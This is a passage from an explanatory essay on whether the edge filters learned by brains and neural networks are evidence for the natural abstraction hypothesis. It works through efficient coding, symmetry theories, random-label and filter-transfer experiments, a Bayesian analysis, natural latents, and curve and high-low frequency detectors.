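The function f combines the neuron's response curve with the rule for changing its connections. Sparse coding has a nonlinear response curve and a linear rule, and ICA has the reverse, but both fit the formula.

If the weights keep a constant length, this kind of learning increases the average of F(wᵀx), where F is the integral of f. For example, when f(u) = u³, F(u) = u⁴/4, so learning moves toward the projection with the largest average fourth power. For whitened images, this is the projection with the highest kurtosis, the same criterion that identified the sources in the two-source worked example.

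Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on whitened photographs. Seven produced localized, oriented filters, and reversing the sign of any of these seven produced random-looking patterns. The other three, a linear function and two symmetric functions, did not produce oriented filters. The linear function cannot distinguish between projections of equal variance. They conclude that about half of all possible functions could produce such filters. The neurons don't need to be sparsely active, and there don't need to be more neurons than inputs.

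Edge filters in V1 are therefore poor evidence that the brain performs sparse coding in particular. But it is easier to predict whether they will appear in a new system, because that depends mostly on the images and little on the learning rule.

These rules all learn without labels. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) studies networks that learn with labels and have no efficiency goal. The networks had to sort inputs into two classes that differed only in how far correlations extended between positions, which made the inputs in one class smoother. The filters still became localized.

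To explain this, Lufkin and colleagues derived an equation for a single neuron early in training. Two terms determine how each weight changes. One limits the overall size of the weights. The other is φ(a), where a is (for inputs with a variance of 1) the correlation between that input position and the neuron's total input in the smoother class. The shape of φ depends on how the input values are distributed:

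| Distribution of input values | φ(0.1) | φ(0.9) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.72 | 9 |
| Always 1 or −1 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 12 |

With Gaussian inputs, φ is exactly proportional to the correlation. With inputs of 1 and −1, the positions most correlated with the neuron's total input get an extra boost. This strengthens their correlation further, and the weights become concentrated in a single local bump.

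Non-Gaussian inputs do not always produce local filters. The neuron did not develop one on elliptical distributions, even when their kurtosis was high. In these distributions, probability depends only on the vector's length after whitening. The two-parameter model of Eichhorn and colleagues belongs to this family. Photographs must therefore differ from that model in some way, however well it fits, or ICA would not favor edges.

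Lufkin and colleagues used idealized inputs, and their equation explains why filters are local but not why they are oriented. Even so, a network can develop local filters by learning to classify, without any pressure for efficiency and without classes that correspond to objects.

### Explanations from symmetry

Some theories begin with symmetry instead of image statistics. A cup is still a cup when it moves to the left, so a system for recognizing cups benefits from outputs that don't change when the image shifts. In *Harmonics of Learning* (2023), Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues proved that if a network in a certain class has this invariance, its weights must be waves.

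The simplest case is a ring of d pixels and a unit that computes |Wx|², where x is the input and W is a list of complex weights. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the output stays the same whenever the whole input moves one place around the ring.
2. Moving the input one way has the same effect as moving the weights the other way. The shifted weights must therefore give the same output as the original weights for every input.
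3. Two lists of weights can do this only if one equals the other multiplied by a constant c of size 1. Each weight is therefore c times the one before it.
4. After d places the weights return to the start, so cᵈ = 1. The weight at position g must then be u × exp(2πikg/d), where k is a whole number and u is a constant.

This is a complex sinusoid. The proof doesn't involve photographs, and the full theorem covers any finite group of transformations. For instance, a network trained to ignore rotations learned circular waves.

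Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't yet apply to ordinary edge filters. It assumes complex weights, while most networks use real ones. It also predicts waves that cover the whole input, whereas Gabor functions are local. Principal components differ from Gabor functions in the same way.

Limiting a cell's input to a small window can make its learned filter local. Poggio, Mutch and colleagues (2013), in *Does invariant recognition predict tuning of neurons in sensory cortex?*, assumed that a cell in V1 receives its input through a Gaussian window, because its connections come from a small region. They then applied a simple Hebbian rule, which finds principal components, to moving patches of natural images. The leading components looked like Gabor functions, and their proportions broadly agreed with data from monkeys, cats and mice. However, the theory also predicted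 a difference in proportions between edge-like and line-like filters, which the data contradicted. Engineers give convolutional networks a window too, so the locality of these networks' filters is partly built in.

Scale-space theory, which Tony Lindeberg helped to develop, derives filters from requirements that a good visual system should meet. It requires, for example, that smoothing treat all directions alike and that no new structure appear as an image becomes coarser. Such requirements lead to Gaussians and their derivatives as the filters for the first stage of vision, as Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, explain. The horizontal derivative of a Gaussian is:

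−(x/σ²) × exp(−(x² + y²) / (2σ²))

A first-derivative filter is positive on one side of its center and negative on the other, which makes it an edge filter. Two such filters are enough to cover every direction, because the derivative in any direction θ is cos θ times the horizontal derivative plus sin θ times the vertical one. The theory describes what a visual system should do, so whether trained networks do it is an empirical question.

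Symmetry and sparse coding can also work together. Most of the patterns in a sparse code are the same edge at different positions, sizes and orientations. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) built these transformations into their model and had it learn just one pattern. The model learned a Gabor-like edge from photographs, and the transformations produced all the copies of it. 100 images were more than enough. At many settings, the model needed only half as many active coefficients as ordinary sparse coding to reconstruct images equally well.

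Efficient coding is therefore one of several ways edge filters can arise, and it may not be how they arose in V1 or AlexNet. But the other ways also depend on general properties of images, such as shift symmetry and non-Gaussian structure, or on a small window. None of them requires a system to learn what a cup or a tree is, so edge filters would not be evidence of shared concepts under any of these explanations.

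### Training on random labels

Training a network on random labels is a more direct test. Each training image gets an arbitrary label that stays fixed throughout training, so one photograph of a dog might be labeled "teapot" and another "bus". With no real categories to learn, the network can reduce its errors only by memorizing images.

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) used this method to find out which parts of a network depend on real categories. They began with VGG-11, a network with eight convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. A later layer contains thousands of 7 × 7 spatial grids, one for each incoming channel of each filter. They treated each grid as a list of 49 numbers, computed the covariance of these lists across the layer, and found its eigenvectors. This is principal component analysis applied to a network's weights instead of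 an image's pixels.

The same few smooth patterns dominated every layer after the first. They grew slightly wider with depth, and neighboring patterns sometimes swapped order. Networks with 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters had recognizable versions of the same patterns, as did networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. When Guth and Ménard trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, the same patterns appeared, slightly distorted.

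Universality here means that the same spatial eigenvectors recur, which is a weaker finding than whole filters recurring, because layers combined the eigenvectors in different proportions. The first layer, which contains the familiar Gabor-like filters, had a different set of eigenvectors. Still, the eigenvectors in later layers hardly depended on what the network was learning to recognize, even though one might have expected the spatial weights there to reflect it.

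Guth and Ménard then built a simplified network to isolate the channel weights. Its spatial filters stayed fixed at the five leading eigenvectors and their negatives, so training could change only how the network combined channels. The network still recovered most of the usual accuracy.

Channel weights are harder to compare than spatial ones. "Left" and "right" mean the same thing in every network, but the 17th feature map in one network may have nothing to do with the 17th in another. Guth and Ménard therefore aligned the two networks first. They gave both the same images x and looked for the rotation A that brings the activity of one layer, h(x), as close as possible to the activity of the other, h′(x):

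minimize the average of ‖A h(x) − h′(x)‖², subject to AᵀA = I

A unit with channel weights w in the first network then corresponds to a unit with weights Aw in the second, because the two produce nearly the same output. After alignment, Guth and Ménard compared the covariances of the channel weights, excluding the part mostly left over from random initialization. Their score is 0 when the two covariances are no more alike than one covariance and a random rotation of itself, and 1 when they differ only as much as expected from sampling a limited number of units.

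Two networks trained on the same true labels from different starting weights had very similar channel weights. The similarity was only about 0.2 between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Real categories therefore have a large effect on channel weights but little effect on the spatial patterns.

Guth and Ménard also compared networks trained on two different sets of random labels. Neither set corresponded to real categories, and an image's label in one set gave no information about its label in the other. The networks' channel weights were still highly similar up to the fifth layer. The experimenters randomly flipped and slightly shifted the images during training, so the weights may have been similar partly because both networks were trained to give an image the same label despite these changes. Similar channel weights also do not prove that two networks have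 learned the same real categories.

Another comparison used networks trained with true labels on different collections of photographs, including two non-overlapping sets of ImageNet classes. Channel weights agreed well over a range of layers, but the agreement weakened in deeper layers. Guth and Ménard expect this because the last layers must distinguish the classes specific to each collection.

The fading of agreement near the output is at most weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. These networks were trained on different categories, so we would expect them to differ there, and the comparison doesn't test whether they would represent a shared category in the same way. The agreement in the middle layers is just as hard to interpret, because Guth and Ménard compared whole populations of weights and did not try to identify what any channel eigenvector responds to.

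### Eight filters in place of 49,632

Depthwise-separable networks keep spatial weights and channel weights separate. An ordinary layer has a spatial grid for every pair of incoming and outgoing channels. In a depthwise-separable layer, the depthwise step applies one spatial grid to each channel, and the pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position separately. With 96 channels in and out and 7 × 7 grids, an ordinary layer has 451,584 weights, while the separable version has 4,704 for the depthwise step and 9,216 for the pointwise step.

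Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of spatial filters that depthwise separable convolutional networks need. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each learned filter with a single number, and used it to generate 50 candidate filters. They then removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage to the network ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. After a second, finer search of the same kind, eight remained.

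To test the eight, they replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with the closest match of the form a × (one of the eight) + b, where a and b are numbers chosen separately for each filter. They did not retrain the network. Accuracy on ImageNet changed as follows:

| Network | Learned filters | Original accuracy | With the eight shapes | With eight random shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
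| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. That the random shapes failed shows that the trained networks are sensitive to their spatial filters and that the match with the eight shapes is not a coincidence. The same shapes also worked in HorNet, which has a substantially different design and was not used in the search.

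Four of the eight filters are tiny off-center differences, similar to the filter with weights 1 and −1. Two resemble the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a Gaussian. The other two are a narrow Gaussian blob and a center with a faint surround of opposite sign. Scale-space theory leads to filters of these kinds, so Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the eight learned shapes with idealized ones computed from the theory. When they put the idealized filters into the trained Tiny network without retraining, accuracy was only 65.7%. When they kept these filters fixed and trained the rest of the network, it reached 82.5%, compared with 82.8% for a network that learned its own filters. The theory thus captures the general form of the filters well. It misses details that an already trained network depends on, but other weights can compensate for their absence during training.

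### Why the same filters work at every depth

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues), an earlier paper from the same group, makes the broader claim that deep filters are general. This contradicts the common view that filters become more specialized toward the output. That view comes largely from a 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who divided ImageNet into man-made and natural classes. They copied layers from a network trained on one half into a network for the other half, froze the copied layers and trained the rest. Accuracy fell as they copied deeper layers.

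Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny but copied only the depthwise filters. A network trained normally on the natural classes reached 86.9% accuracy, and so did one whose depthwise filters all came from a network trained on the man-made classes. Shuffling the copied filters across layers reduced accuracy only to 86.2%. Copying filters from only the first three layers and repeating them throughout the network also gave 86.9%.

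This is possible because a depthwise filter operates on one feature map at a time, and its computation doesn't depend on what the map represents. The filter with weights 1 and −1 marks changes from left to right. On a map of brightness, it finds the edges of shadows and branches. On a later map that responds to trees, the same filter would mark where a group of trees begins and ends. Differences and local averages are useful on either map, so later layers have little need for new spatial filters. The channel weights determine whether a map responds to brightness, bark or trees. Within a ConvNeXt block, only the depthwise filters combine information from different positions, so they can stay simple throughout the network while the maps become more complex.

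"Deep filters are general" is therefore a claim about spatial weights. Two networks could use the same eight filters in every layer and still represent different things, because their channel weights can differ. A network trained on random labels is an extreme case, since it develops much the same spatial patterns as an ordinary network but has no real categories to represent.

Babaiee and colleagues also tried copying the pointwise weights, which mix the channels. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the weights came from a network trained on the same data. On food photographs, for instance, it fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. Specialization to the training data cannot explain this drop, because the data were identical. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the remaining weights had trouble adapting to the copied ones, which were frozen. The experiment does not show how general channel weights are,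 and any agreement about concepts would have to appear in those weights or in the activity they produce.

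## How much can an already predicted result support a wider claim?

Anyone who cites edge filters in support of the natural abstraction hypothesis is inferring something about late layers from the first one. The best-known version of this inference comes from interpretability, the study of what the units and weights inside trained networks do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. This claim, which they called universality, goes well beyond the shared spatial patterns that Guth and Ménard found, because it covers whole features and circuits.

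Olah and colleagues start from the accepted fact that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters. They ask whether it would be surprising for the same features to form in later layers too, if those layers also contain meaningful features. If the same features do form in several layers, it would be natural for similar weights to connect them.

This is an argument from analogy, and Olah and colleagues present it cautiously. They call universality speculative and compare their three main claims about networks to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They describe their evidence as anecdotal because it consists of a couple of low-level features that they had seen in several networks. They suspect that universality is true, but leave open whether these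 features are "the exception or the rule".

Finding correlated units in different networks would not be enough to show that the networks share a high-level concept. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs, although they represent different things. Researchers would have to characterize a feature in detail and then show that this feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many networks.

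The choice of features to compare also matters. InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues studied most closely, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Nobody knows what to look for in another network to match such a neuron. Edge detectors are easy to recognize, and researchers already expected them from neuroscience. Suppose people can recognize 20 of a network's 100 features, and all 20 recur in other networks. A researcher who compares only those 20 will report complete agreement, even if none of the other 80 recur.

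*Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, part of a debate about Wentworth's program, says that researchers have managed to interpret circuits mainly where these are very small and simple, such as edge detectors. *Natural Abstractions* calls the evidence from machine learning mixed, partly because some features appear in one network and not in another. Selecting examples is hardly a problem for the first layer, because anyone can display all of its filters as small images, but it becomes a problem when a few recognizable features are taken to represent everything in the later layers.

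### The evidence in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the edge filters should count. Let S be the claim that different minds form the same high-level concepts, and let E be the discovery of edge filters in networks trained on photographs. Then:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | not S) P(not S)]

The evidence enters only through P(E | S) and P(E | not S), the probabilities of finding edge filters if S is true and if it is false. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, determines how far the evidence should move anyone. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each row starts from a probability of 0.50 for S:

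| Evidence | Probability if S is true | Probability if S is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filters, given efficient coding | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Edge filters, if nothing else predicted them | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| A specific feature that nobody expected | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 in the first row reflects the critics' objection that efficient coding makes edge filters likely whether or not minds share concepts. Finding edge filters therefore raises the probability of the wider claim only from 0.50 to 0.51. The objection holds even if efficient coding is the wrong account of V1 or AlexNet, because the other ways edge filters could arise don't require shared concepts either.

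The third row shows why a surprising discovery would count for so much more. Olah and colleagues write that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks revealed a feature that was unknown in biology and neuroscientists then found it in animals. Such a feature might be fairly unlikely even if universality were true. It would still be strong evidence, because it would be far less likely otherwise. (Their claim concerns features in general, so even this discovery would bear on shared concepts only if the feature were itself a high-level one.)

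The formula for the strength of evidence doesn't include dates, so an old observation can support a new hypothesis if the alternatives made it improbable. The edge filters are weaker evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis because Olshausen and Field's earlier theory made them probable while assuming nothing about concepts, not because Olshausen and Field published long before Wentworth proposed it.

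Adding more networks and more species doesn't help much either, because the cases are not independent. Once one network has learned edge filters from photographs, almost everyone will expect the next network to learn them too, whatever they believe about concepts. The same applies to animals that see by the same light in similar surroundings. Even if the cases were independent, it would take about 17 with the ratio in the first row to provide as much evidence as one with the ratio in the second.

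Under the numbers in the first row, a failure would have been more informative than the success, because the success was already expected. If photographs had not produced edge filters, the probability of S would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.17. Even these numbers may overstate the connection between S and edge filters, since a network could conceivably recognize trees without Gabor-like filters. If S has no bearing on early layers, edge filters are equally probable whether or not S is true, and finding them is no evidence for S.

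### Is efficient coding a rival explanation?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it is compatible with efficient coding, since both start from the structure of the environment. Wentworth expects that structure to determine concepts such as "tree" much as it determines edge filters. *Convergence of abstractions* calls abstractions "objective" to the extent that the environment determines them, and edge filters fit that description well. On this view, efficient coding describes the proposed mechanism in a case simple enough to calculate.

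In *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, Jan Kirchner writes that a wide range of neural phenomena emerge as optimal solutions to functional requirements, and counts this in favor of universality. A critic could argue that the same phenomena can be explained without shared concepts.

The reply is partly right, and another calculation shows how far it goes. Let M be the claim that the environment's structure determines what early layers learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives M a probability of 0.8, and gives S a probability of 0.6 if M is true and 0.1 if it is false. The overall probability of S is then:

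0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

If the edge filters convince this person that M is true, the probability of S rises to 0.60, so anyone who seriously doubted that environments could shape representations in this way has learned something. But someone who had already accepted M because of the calculations of the 1990s would have started at 0.60 and stayed there when AlexNet's filters appeared. Only evidence about whether the mechanism extends from edges to concepts can take either person above 0.60, however much more evidence for M they see.

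In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give universal behaviors a similarly limited role. They say that behaviors shared across systems help clarify which phenomena need explaining. Edge filters were one such phenomenon, and several explanations for them now exist. The filters support a claim about high-level concepts only to the extent that those explanations also apply to such concepts.

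The explanations might apply only to the first few layers, even if people and networks share many concepts. Image statistics could determine the edge filters while leaving some freedom in how later layers combine edges and curves. People and networks could then share the concepts of cat and tree for a different reason, which is that the physical world contains separate objects and living things come in kinds. Agreement might break down again for worldviews, which often differ greatly between people with similar experience. In that case, shared edge filters would not be evidence for a shared concept of a tree, even though both would be common to many minds.

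Networks trained on ImageNet seem to combine familiar low-level features with stranger high-level ones. Defenders of the wider claim can argue that ImageNet covers so little of the world that a network can score well with poor concepts, and that broader training would improve them. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, Rohin Shah guesses that AI systems will become easier to interpret as they start to use human concepts. He expects sufficiently intelligent systems to find better concepts that are alien to people, but thinks that systems ten times as intelligent as humans would probably still use understandable ones.

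If narrow training explains a network's strange concepts by leaving them immature, they should resemble the concepts of small children, who also have limited data and ability. If they differ from children's concepts without being uniformly better or worse, the same low-level features can support more than one set of high-level concepts. Without such a test, defenders could count every familiar late feature as support and dismiss every strange one as a product of bad training.

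### What each theory keeps

Efficient coding and natural abstraction both explain why a system would summarize its input, but the summaries have different purposes. If an image patch shows bark, Olshausen and Field's code must reproduce the cracks, and nothing outside the patch affects how the code is scored. A natural abstraction is a summary used to make what *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls "far-away" predictions, and the cracks are useless for those.

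Encoding an image patch without losing information can take many more bits than keeping only what helps predict another patch. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two widely separated patches from a photograph of a forest, which is either oak or pine with equal probability. Either patch is enough to tell which, so they share 1 bit of information. Each patch also contains 20 bits of detail unrelated to the other. A lossless code for X₁ therefore needs 21 bits, while predicting X₂ from X₁ requires only the 1 shared bit.

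The two theories are compatible, even though Barlow's principle is to remove redundancy and the forest type is redundant, because both patches contain it. A code for both patches together could store the forest type once, reducing the total from 42 bits to 41. Efficient coding on a large enough scale would therefore give a system some reason to represent the forest type separately. But the saving is small, and the code would still keep all 40 bits of detail. The calculations of the 1990s could not have shown even this small incentive, because they coded small patches one at a time.

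### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical account of when one system's concepts must be translatable into another's. Their main evidence for convergence includes babies' ability to learn a word from a handful of examples, which requires them to have already singled out the likely meanings, rather than edge filters. *Natural Abstractions* considers similarities between human minds weak evidence about minds in general. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't depend on any of this evidence.

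They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. The agents may explain their observations by different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
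- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

The forest type meets both conditions. So does the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, at least approximately, because you can determine it from any sizable portion of the gas, and the detailed states of distant portions are independent once you know it. The conditions are strict, so many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value.

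The central theorem is that any latent variable that satisfies mediation determines any latent variable that satisfies redundancy. The mediating variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. This includes the value of any redundant variable, because X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₁ is fixed and cannot vary with X₂. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent would therefore have to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

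The results also hold approximately when the conditions are only nearly met. In one example, Carol flips a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, takes the median (the more common side), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median nearly satisfies redundancy, since the two batches usually give the same answer, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

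The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple. Suppose Bob's latent is a lossless ICA code for X₁. It satisfies mediation for the same reason X₁ does, so it determines the forest type, just as the raw pixels do. An efficient code can therefore contain a natural latent without representing it any more directly than the photograph does.

Wentworth and Lorell say convergence was not the main focus of their paper, but they offer two intuitive reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it suits a system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. Neither reason applies to a system that reconstructs its whole input.

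### Is an edge a natural latent?

Whether an edge meets the conditions depends on how you divide the image. In the tiny image from the first section, a black band runs from top to bottom between two white areas. Suppose the band's left edge is equally likely to be in any of three places in the left half of the image, its right edge is equally likely to be in any of three places in the right half, and the two positions are independent.

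If X₁ is the top half of the image and X₂ the bottom half, each half shows where both edges are. Given those positions, neither half contains any further information about the other, so the pair of positions is an exact natural latent. If X₁ is instead the left half and X₂ the right half, the right half gives no information about the left edge's position, and all log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about it remain. The two halves share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant.

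In real photographs, a straight boundary that crosses two neighboring regions comes close to satisfying redundancy, because each region shows roughly where the boundary is. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the regions usually also share lighting, contrast and texture. For distant regions, redundancy fails too, because a boundary in one corner seldom shows where the boundaries are in another.

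Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the color of a bike, which you can work out from any small patch of a picture of the bike. Two patches can be at opposite ends of the frame and still reveal the same color. The color belongs to the whole object, whereas the exact position of an edge matters only near that edge. (Color alone wouldn't satisfy mediation if the patches also shared, say, the same lighting.)

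The defenders' reply is stronger if it is about the filters rather than individual edges. Let X₁ and X₂ be two large collections of photographs instead of two parts of one photograph. A network can learn edge filters from either collection, so the filters come close to satisfying redundancy. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased die, where two sets of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. In this sense, edge filters are a summary that many learners can get from the environment.

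But edge filters do not satisfy mediation, because the collections have far more in common than edges. Both may contain trees, for instance, which no one could predict from the edge filters alone. The filters are therefore more like Carol's median than like the coin's bias. Two people who agree on the median know only that the coin favors heads, which is true of many coins. Likewise, two networks that share edge filters have learned something that is true of almost any collection of photographs. To support the hypothesis, the networks would have to agree on more of what the collections have in common, including the trees.

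### The premise that would connect edges to concepts

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, argues that systems converge almost entirely because they have similar senses, environments, physical limits and goals. Its first example is two systems that are identical except that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first would form a concept of blue. Edge filters depend on the senses even more, since an animal that could only smell would have no images to learn them from. Few people would count that against the hypothesis, but it limits what edge filters can show about the "wide variety" of minds the hypothesis covers.

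The essay also describes a game in which the concepts useful to a system depend on its goals. A system sees a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels and can change any pixel. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and another for black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square and white ones around it. If both must use short programs, the first benefits from a concept of "top half" and the second from a concept of "middle square".

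One weakness of this counterexample is that the game starts from a random arrangement of pixels. If each pixel is independent, no part of the grid gives information about another, so by Wentworth and Lorell's definition the initial grid has no natural latent apart from a constant. The environment has no shared structure of its own, so the goals determine which concepts are useful. A harder test would give two systems different goals in an environment that has such structure.

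A reply to the essay, in defense of the hypothesis, accepts this kind of test. It argues that showing that systems with different goals and constraints fail to converge would be one of the clearest ways to disprove the hypothesis, but only if the environment and goals reward fairly general-purpose abilities and the systems actually acquire them. Differences in senses matter less for capable systems. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they have developed useful concepts of both.

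One candidate for the missing premise is that general ability requires nearly all of an environment's natural abstractions, so capable systems will end up with the same ones. Edge filters cannot test this because they also appear in systems with no general ability, including a single layer of ICA filters and networks that memorize random labels. A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that a theorem about convergence might also require assumptions about the loss function or the learning algorithm's biases. Edge filters need few such assumptions because many learning rules produce them.

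According to the reply, the hypothesis also makes a distinctive prediction: weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but those should come from a discrete set, not a continuous range. Edge filters don't fit this pattern well, because their orientation, wavelength and phase can all vary continuously, and systems that learn them share the general type of filter but not a particular set.

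## Do features more complex than edges also recur?

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which form a few layers after the edge filters, recur in several separately trained networks. A curve detector responds to a curved line or boundary. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. Neuroscientists have since found cells in mice that resemble high-low frequency detectors.

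### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each detector responds most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and a particular orientation. As a curve rotates, one detector's response fades while the next one's grows. Together, the detectors cover all orientations.

An edge that follows a circle with a radius of 60 pixels turns by 30/60 = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, over 30 pixels. A curve detector therefore needs to combine pieces of edge whose orientations change gradually. It mainly uses input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simpler curve detector to the full one. The positive weights in the grid trace the curve if the two detectors have similar orientations, but the weights along that path are negative if the orientations are opposite, so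 a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its curve detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The shared spatial patterns that Guth and Ménard found would not be enough to produce a curve detector, which must also combine the right feature maps at the right positions. If curve detectors recur, some channel weights must also be similar across the networks.

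### High-low frequency detectors

A small example shows why a first-layer filter can't do the work of a high-low frequency detector. This row of pixels has fine stripes on the left and smooth gray on the right:

1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5

Both halves have an average brightness of 0.5, so a filter that compares their brightness gives 0. A filter could match these particular stripes, but swapping black and white would reverse the sign of its response. Detecting the change in texture takes two steps. The first filter, with weights 1 and −1, gives 1, −1, 1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0. Dropping the signs leaves 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0. A second filter then subtracts the average of the last three values from the average of the first three, which gives 1 whichever way the stripes are colored.

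*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in InceptionV1, in the layer just before the curve detectors. Their strongest inputs come from two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The fine group has positive weights on one side of the detector and negative weights on the other, and the coarse group has the reverse. All fifteen use the same two groups, arranged at different angles.

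High-low frequency detectors help find the boundaries of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. In a photograph of a hummingbird, the feathers may be sharp and the leaves behind them blurred, so the texture changes at the bird's outline even where the brightness does not. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. These eight also use edges and color contrast, and many of them respond the same way whichever side has the finer texture. The detectors also respond to texture changes within an object, such as where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets the shiny screen, so they are not themselves boundary detectors.

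### Recurrence across networks

Olah and colleagues show examples of both features in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw such features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labeled by type of place. They call this evidence anecdotal.

The later paper *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, they combine a fine-texture component with a coarse-texture one, as in InceptionV1. This partly addresses the worry that two different features might merely respond to the same photographs, because the weights that produce the feature are similar too. The evidence from Places365 is weaker, with three candidate detectors in one version of AlexNet.

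All these examples come from convolutional networks trained on photographs, and nobody reports how many networks were searched without finding such features. The journal Distill announced three articles on curve detectors, but its list of contents has only two, on how the detectors behave and how they work. The list includes no systematic comparison across networks.

Searching neuron by neuron can also miss features, because a network might have features that no single neuron represents. Gorton (2024) studied the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity for each input as a combination of a few learned directions. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features.

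### A test in mice

Some neuroscientists had told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate for their stronger test, a feature found first in networks and then in animals. The closest result so far comes from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, who first posted their work as a preprint in 2023. Their experiment had four steps:

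1. They showed 5,100 photographs from ImageNet to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of V1 neurons.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. Across 33,714 neurons, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after correction for noise.
3. For each neuron, they used the model to generate the most exciting image, and then 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response.
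4. The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons.

The varied images evoked 75% of the response to the most exciting image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. Randomly altered versions of that image were closer to it pixel by pixel than the varied images were, yet evoked only 55% as much response as they did.

For many neurons, the varied images had two parts, one that always contained the same pattern and another that could contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. The neurons responded 86% as strongly to images built this way as they had to the varied images. They responded only 31% as strongly to images in which the texture could shift everywhere.

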